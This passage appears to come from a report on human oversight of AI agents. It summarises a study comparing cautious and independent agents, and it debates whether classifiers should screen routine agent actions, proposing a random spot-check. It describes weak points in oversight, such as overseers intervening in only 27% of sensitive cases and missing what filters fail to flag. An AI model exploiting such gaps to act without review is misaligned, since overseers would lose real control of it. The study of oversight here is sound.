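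Participants considered the cautious agent more ethical and overrode its division of the work less often. With that agent, they also scored slightly higher on a measure of meaningful human control that combined their knowledge of the situation, understanding of the agent, interventions and sense of responsibility. The averages were 51 and 47 out of 100, so neither arrangement gave people firm control.

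Participants also saw different information about each decision. Some saw only the sensitivity score, others also saw how much each feature had contributed to it, and a third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions from the agents. With the independent agent, they did so more often as the decisions became more sensitive, while the other groups showed no such trend. This is some of the best evidence that a display can make people weigh harm, but the effect was weak, and the explanations made no reliable difference to the overall control score.

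Oversight was weakest for the decisions that the independent agent kept. Participants could take these back, and Verhagen and colleagues thought they should when the score was 4.2 or higher, the level at which people in the earlier survey became uncomfortable with an agent deciding. In that range, participants intervened only 27% of the time. Only 38 of the 72 noticed that the two agents divided the work differently. If a designer sets the threshold too high, people are unlikely to correct it.

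Verhagen and colleagues did not measure a catch rate, and most participants rescued every victim under either arrangement. They also did not report felt responsibility separately from the rest of the control score. In interviews with 22 participants, those who had seen the consequences often gave human responsibility as their reason for taking over, while nobody who had seen only the score did. With so few interviews, this is suggestive at best.

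Nobody supervised more than one agent at a time, either. Suppose a fleet faces 100 difficult decisions an hour. If its agents were all cautious, they would send the overseer 71 of them, leaving her about 50 seconds for each. Independent agents would send her only 19, leaving her more than three minutes for each, but would decide the other 81 without her. People trusted the cautious agents more in the simulation, but those agents would also overwhelm an overseer sooner.

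### Whether machines should screen the routine cases

Supporters of machine screening can point out that people already check routine actions poorly. Anthropic's classifier blocked a far larger share of dangerous commands than its human testers did, although the two faced different sets of commands. Reading nine harmless requests for every serious one also leaves a person less time for the serious one. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so people evidently can say no when a request is worth thinking about. On this view, screening protects moral engagement by saving people's attention for decisions that need it.

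Critics reply that a person cannot store attention until she needs it. Someone who sees only the difficult cases has no recent experience of normal ones to compare them with. She doesn't know what the agent did in the hour before it asked her, and may not feel that its work is hers. The colonoscopy study supports the worry about skill. Skitka's study gives some support to the worry about context, because the students stopped noticing events that their aid failed to flag. The evidence on ownership is more indirect. People felt less responsible for a drone crash when an AI had left them only one option, but an overseer who receives a few open questions may have more choice than one who clicks through hundreds of prompts.

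The two sides' positions overlap. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose automatic checks, and want to reserve people's attention for decisions that require human judgment. But they argue that better tools are not enough without practice, rest and proper incentives. Supporters of screening also need people who can still judge the cases that reach them.

Supporters of filtering have the better case on catch rates, at least for dangers that a filter can recognize. It is unclear who is right about moral engagement. No trial has compared overseers who see everything with overseers who see only the serious cases, and measured both what they catch and how responsible they feel. Such a trial would have to last for months, because the benefit that supporters predict should appear on the first day, while the harm that critics predict would take time to develop.

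*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes, as a compromise, reserving some decisions for people even when a machine could handle them. For example, an overseer could judge a random 2% of 1,000 routine requests a day, which would take her 20 minutes at a minute each. This would stop very little harm directly, because if the filter wrongly allowed five harmful requests a day, she would see one of them about every ten days. But it would give her regular practice, a sense of what her agents normally do, and an occasional chance to discover that the filter is wrong.
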